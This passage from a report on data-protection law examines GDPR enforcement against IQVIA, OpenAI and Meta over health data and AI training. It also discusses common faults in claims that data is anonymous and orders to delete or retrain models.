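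IQVIA presented itself as only a technical and financial partner in a project led by a doctors' society. The Garante found that IQVIA had been a controller from the moment of collection, because it chose the add-on, paid for it, owned the database and used the data for its own business. It therefore could not rely on *EDPS v SRB* as a recipient that sees only coded data. The company had commissioned its two risk assessments from a firm in its own group, and the Garante treated this as further evidence that IQVIA was in charge.

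According to Hennis, the Garante applied all three older criteria and treated data that failed any one of them as personal. That is stricter than the EDPB's draft, under which a failure only calls for further analysis. The difference probably did not decide the case, because the Garante also found that re-identification was possible in practice. The Garante's main findings concern identification, but a code that joins a patient's records within one database is also a linkage problem under the 2014 definition.

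Because the data counted as personal, IQVIA had also breached other requirements. It had no adequate legal basis, had not properly informed patients and had not done an impact assessment. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reports that it had also set no retention periods and that some records dated from 2001. If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days to correct these breaches or let the doctors anonymise the records themselves. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

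France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that the company had obtained authorisations for two databases of personal health data, but argued after *EDPS v SRB* that the data was anonymous. The CNIL rejected this argument because of the unique patient codes, the depth of the data and the possibility of combining it with public information, so it considered both identification and linkage. The fine was for breaches of the authorisations and of other rules, such as the duty to inform pharmacy customers.

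### Four faults in claims of anonymity

The most obvious fault in the Italian case is that IQVIA checked only for names and other direct identifiers, and it did not do that check well. Doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, and the add-on did not remove those details. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, with health data for about 3,080 of them. Searching the free-text fields would probably have found many of these details, but it would not have fixed the problem of the fixed codes.

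Another fault is to assume that a contract prevents re-identification. The Garante held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not a company intends to use it. A promise not to re-identify anyone is evidence of intention but does not remove the ability. The EDPB took a similar view of Google's search data, allowing contracts only as a supplement to technical measures. An assessor should therefore ask what a recipient could do if it ignored the contract.

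Testing only once is particularly risky for a database that keeps growing, because an early test is weak evidence of later risk. In the calculation above, a patient with one recorded visit is one of 1,250 candidates, but a few years later, with more visits recorded, the same patient may be nearly unique.

Finally, a single risk score can hide the higher risk to people with unusual records. The average patient in the calculation shares sex and birth year with 6,249 others, but a man of 104 may share them with nobody, which would make him identifiable even without his visit records. The hospital's file therefore has a separate row for its 50 most unusual patients.

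### The annulled fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then lifted the ban when the company agreed to cooperate. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists five alleged breaches by OpenAI: not notifying the Garante of the data breach, giving people inadequate information, having no system for checking users' ages, not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered, and not showing that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started. The last alleged breach is partly a failure of documentation, which a dated assessment could have prevented. None of the five depends on whether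 anyone could identify people, link their data or infer anything about them from the models.

The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. When a company's processing affects several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment normally takes the lead. Ireland's authority took on that role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, but the court held that any case still pending had to go to Ireland.

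The full grounds of the ruling, available since May, show that it did not overturn the substance of the decision, although the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said it had. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as legal scholars quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* point out. The judgment is from a court of first instance, so it may not be final. The Garante had already sent the Irish authority its material on continuing infringements, and that authority could still decide whether the training was lawful.

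### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts, comments and profile pictures of adult Facebook and Instagram users, and on their interactions with its AI model. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

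According to Loschelder (2025), the court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, and no further appeal is possible in the urgent proceedings. The court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data that it could not reliably anonymise in full. It counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that users could object and that the data would contain no unique identifiers such as names or email addresses. Freshfields (2025) also mentions the right to object and technical de-identification among Meta's safeguards.

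Removing direct identifiers therefore helped Meta's case because it reduced the harm from processing personal data, although it had not been enough to support IQVIA's argument that the GDPR did not apply. A controller that is unsure whether its data is anonymous may be safer treating the data as personal and citing the removal of identifiers as a safeguard.

The ruling is weak evidence about what Meta's models reveal. The court decided before the training began, so nobody could test the resulting model for any of the three risks. It also made only a preliminary assessment, and Facultas (2025) notes that full proceedings could raise new points. The Irish and Hamburg authorities considered the plan lawful, but the Irish authority intended to monitor the training.

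Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the reasons important guidance for any company that wants to train AI on customer data. The hospital should be more careful, because its patients did not publish their diagnoses and offering them a right to object would not replace an exception for health data.

### Orders to delete or retrain a model

Authorities can take milder measures than deletion. In 2025, the Garante provisionally restricted data processing by the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people (Garante Privacy, 2026). It had imposed a similar restriction on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that January. Such an order can stop a company from processing people's data, but it leaves the model's parameters intact. The orders against IQVIA concerned databases and did not require anyone to delete or retrain a model.

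In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

To comply with such an order, the hospital would need to know who has copies of its parameters. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must tell each recipient about an erasure of personal data unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Its file should therefore list every copy it has sent out.

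An order to retrain creates a different problem, because the hospital plans to delete its training copy after testing. Deletion supports data minimisation but leaves the hospital without the dataset it would need. It can rebuild the dataset from its patient files, leaving out the unlawfully used records, if it has kept the program that selected and coarsened the data. A developer that scraped web pages and then deleted them may not be able to rebuild its dataset.
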